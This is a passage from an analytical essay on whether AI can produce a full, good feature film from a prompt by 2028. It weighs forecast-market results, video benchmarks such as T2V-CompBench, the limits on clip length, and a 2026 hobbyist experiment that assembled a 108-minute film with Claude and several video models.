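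The capability forecasts in the table have an average score of 0.22, against 0.01 for the release forecasts. This does not show that release is easier to predict. The 1% forecast comes from the end of RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-generated film or episode be released by Netflix, Hulu, Disney+* (2023), when forecasters could see that no such film was about to appear, while the 32% forecast covered the next three years. The capability questions also all resolved No, so anyone who generally doubted AI would have done well on them.

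Two questions about dates show the difference between the types better, though Metaculus had not settled either by mid-2025. Metaculus' *When will a generative model produce a realistic 2-minute video* (2019) closed at the end of 2021. The median forecast was January 2023, and forecasters gave a 75% chance of success by the end of that year. They were about right on length, since Nintil noted in November 2022 that Phenaki, an early video generator, had produced videos of more than two minutes. But the objects in such videos wobbled, appeared and disappeared. If no realistic video existed by the end of 2023, the 75% forecast scores 0.56.

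The other question was Metaculus' *When will OpenAI publicly release Sora, its text-to-video model?* (2024). In October 2024, its 15 forecasters had a median release date of 9 February 2025 and gave only a 25% chance of release before 22 December 2024. OpenAI opened Sora to paying ChatGPT subscribers that December, earlier than the median forecast. The question was still open in July 2025, with a median of 11 July 2025. By then the forecasters may have been predicting whether a subscription service counted as a public release.

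The strictest capability questions were about animals. Manifold's *Will AI generate realistic video of animal movement before 2026?* required a video that nobody could distinguish from a real five-second clip. It resolved No in January 2026, as *Will AI generate realistic video of animal movement before 2025?* had done. Like Vitor, the creator wanted to know whether an AI had an internal model of the world, in this case of "how animals look and move". A trader on the earlier question pointed out that someone could exploit the rules by training a model to reproduce one real video of a dog whatever the prompt. The creator admitted that rulings on such cases might be subjective, because companies publish little about their training data.

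These results do not rule out a Yes in 2028. The animal clip had to pass for real footage, while the film only has to be good, though for 1,440 times as long.

Prizes and commercial success are a poor guide to what an AI can do by itself. RAND's background note mentions an AI text-to-video film that won a jury award at Cannes in 2023, long before any system could make a film unaided. *Gods Don't Give Gifts* may soon be a similar case. According to 24tv.ua's *Голливуд, держись*, the studio Fable and a YouTuber describe the film as entirely AI-generated and plan to release it in US cinemas on 4 December 2026 and submit it for the Oscar for best animated feature. The Academy considers how large a part people played in the creative work, whereas in Alexander's market a film counts for less the more people contribute to it.

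Metaculus has open questions on when wholly AI-generated feature films will achieve popular and critical success, and forecasters are very uncertain about both. In October 2025, the median date for *When will an original, wholly AI-generated feature film rank #1* (2022), which is about popular streaming services, was June 2029, and the middle half of the forecast ran from January 2027 to July 2038. The median for *When will AI wholly create an original, critically-acclaimed feature film?* (2023) was July 2030 as of March 2025.

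### Why composition is harder in video

An image generator has to put the lipstick on the fox only once, while a video generator has to keep it there as the fox turns, walks behind the astronaut and comes out again. Nintil calculated that a two-hour film at 24 frames a second has about 172,000 frames. For a 90% chance that every frame is right, each frame would need a chance above 0.999999. As Nintil acknowledged, this treats the frames as independent, which they aren't. A model that draws the fox correctly in one frame will probably do so in the next, and mistakes are more likely when the fox leaves the picture or the scene changes.

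Video also includes relations that a still picture cannot show, such as who moves towards whom and what happens first. T2V-CompBench, a benchmark of 1,400 prompts described in *DyST-XL* (2025), has 200 prompts for each of seven skills:

| Skill | What the video has to get right |
|---|---|
| Consistent attribute binding | Each property stays with its object |
| Dynamic attribute binding | A property changes as the prompt describes |
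| Spatial relationships | Objects are in the stated positions |
| Motion binding | Each object moves in the stated direction |
| Action binding | Each character performs its own action |
| Object interactions | Objects affect each other as described |
| Numeracy | The number of objects is correct |

Software gives each video a score from 0 to 1. An object detector checks positions and numbers, a motion-tracking program measures direction, and models that answer questions about video judge the rest. The result for each skill is the average over 200 videos. As with GenEval 2, the image benchmark, an average of 0.6 does not mean that 60% of the videos were right. The sample is also small enough that, if each video simply passed or failed, two models with a true success rate of 50% could differ by ten points by chance.

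A change over time needs more careful checking than a fixed property. For example, *VBench-2.0* (2025), another benchmark, uses three questions for a prompt in which an object changes colour, covering how the object looks at the start, how it looks at the end, and whether it changed. Without the third question, a video that showed both versions side by side could pass.

Published examples show open video models failing at simple relations. In *Compositional Video Generation via Inference-Time Guidance* (2026), CogVideoX-5B failed to show a robot rolling towards a cone and mishandled a child giving water to a bird, while Wan2.2-14B placed a deer beside a fox when the prompt had the deer jumping away. *Comp-Attn* (2025) reports that two other systems had trouble placing a book to the left of a bird. Both papers present methods for fixing such errors, so their developers had a reason to choose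 examples that existing models got wrong. The models are also smaller than the best commercial ones. However, The Markup's *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* (January 2026) concluded that video generators, including leading products, still struggled with complex natural movement such as dancing.

### What video systems could do in 2026

The best systems still generated only short clips. FutureSearch's *In early 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full* (2026), an analysis by a company that builds AI forecasters, collected the developers' figures for clip length. Microsoft's documentation for Sora 2 listed lengths of 1 to 20 seconds, Google's test videos for Veo 3.1 lasted about eight seconds, and Kling 3.0 could generate about 15 seconds.

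Long clips take a lot of computation, partly because many models generate all the frames together. Tianwei Yin, a researcher at the image-editing company Reve, explained in Scientific American's *AI Video Streaming Is Coming. Will It Be Watchable?* that generating one frame at a time limits the computation needed at each step. He expected systems to generate five-minute videos by the following year and hour-long ones soon after.

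Software can join clips into a film, so the video model does not have to generate it all at once. In February 2024 Alexander described what he called the dumbest way to do this. GPT-4 would write a plot summary, expand it into a 100-point outline and then into 100 one-minute scenes, and Sora would generate each scene. He thought this needed incremental improvement, not a breakthrough.

In July 2026 a hobbyist tried something similar with much newer models. *Can an LLM make a feature length movie on its own* describes an adaptation of William Hope Hodgson's novel *The House on the Borderland*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote the storyboard, ran the video generators and coordinated 11 other models, which supplied pictures, narration, music and reviews of the results. The film lasts 108 minutes and uses 849 of the 6,358 clips the project generated.

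The hobbyist called the film a failure "even with my assistance", which amounted to about 400 lines of corrections written after watching each cut. Veo 3.1, which produced most of the footage, made errors of spatial relations, binding and negation that would be familiar from image generators. It often confused left and right, gave lines of dialogue to the wrong character, and included things it had been told to leave out. Other faults were specific to film. Claude's first storyboard for the five-hour audiobook ran to only 49 minutes, and Claude kept putting too much action into eight-second shots. One viewer wrote that there was almost no continuity between cuts.

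The project shows that by 2026 length was no longer the hardest part of Alexander's question. It is less conclusive about quality, because one person made it on a small budget. The hobbyist used Veo for most of the film because Google's higher-ranked Gemini Omni Flash could not extend its clips beyond 12 seconds. Another reader pointed to 20-minute animated episodes made with a rival generator, Seedance 2. The episodes were significantly better but had more human guidance.

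### What a Yes in 2028 would require

A system that makes films from clips needs to detect its own errors. A two-hour film needs 900 eight-second clips. Suppose each attempt at a clip has an independent 50% chance of being right, and a perfect checker rejects every faulty clip so that it can be replaced. Allowing up to 14 attempts per clip then gives about a 95% chance that all 900 will be right. This is the wager's best-of-ten rule on a larger scale. But if the checker wrongly accepts one faulty clip in five, about 150 of the 900 will be faulty.

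The July 2026 project ran into both problems. It generated more than seven clips for each one it used, but a shot that failed once was much more likely to fail again. The hobbyist also listed the language models' poor vision and hearing among the main obstacles. Claude tended to fix the most common types of error and then treat the job as finished. Better video models would help, and so would a reviewer that detects changes in a character's face and finishes a list of 400 corrections.

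The plot may be harder to check than the pictures. A program can compare a character's face in two clips, but it is less clear how it should decide that a scene is dull or a joke comes too late. FutureSearch cites two AI feature films heavily edited by people, *Hell Grind* (95 minutes) and *Dreams of Violets* (75 minutes), and reports complaints about nonsensical plots and awkward dialogue. If films have these faults even when people choose the clips, an AI working alone is further from avoiding them.

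Traders have also debated what "to a prompt" allows. Most who discussed it thought supplying a complete script would be cheating. One suggested that the test should be whether a person could make one film with 20 seconds of prompting, or 1,000 films with 20,000 seconds. Under that test, someone could spend months building software that combines any number of models, but nobody could correct an individual film. Manifold's *Another way of putting it* has a written rule that allows a prompt of up to 2,048 characters and excludes any film for which a person chose or joined the shots. Alexander's market has no such rule, so its outcome will depend on his interpretation.

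The outcome will also depend on what he considers "pretty good". Manifold's companion market on bad films, *In 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full low-quality*, uses the famously poor *The Room* as its standard and stood at 68% in September 2024. The main market was at about 40% both before and after that date. Any system that could make a good film could also make a bad one, so the two probabilities together imply about a 59% chance that a system able to make *The Room* could also make something like a studio film. That seems too high, given how much harder people find the second task, although the low-quality market had only 205 traders.

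Cost is not an obstacle under Alexander's terms. At Omni Flash's price of ten cents a second, all the footage for the July 2026 film would have cost about $5,100. That is very little for a studio, but it is about 50 times the limit in Manifold's *In 2030, which of the following prompts will an AI be able*. That market also requires an affordable public service, whereas a laboratory could spend far more on a single private demonstration and still satisfy the 2028 market. FutureSearch thinks such a demonstration is possible but a Yes is very unlikely overall.

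Others are more confident. The hobbyist expects the problems with the July film to be fixed by the end of 2027, which would be just in time. In a post quoted in Instapundit's *20 MINUTES INTO THE FUTURE* (2026), Elon Musk promised on 22 July 2026 that his company's Grok Imagine would make a full-length film of the *Odyssey* before the end of the year. The director Joe Russo predicted in April 2023 that there would be a fully AI-made film within two years. Even if Musk's film appears on time, it will count towards Alexander's market only if Grok made it from a prompt, without people selecting and repairing the shots.
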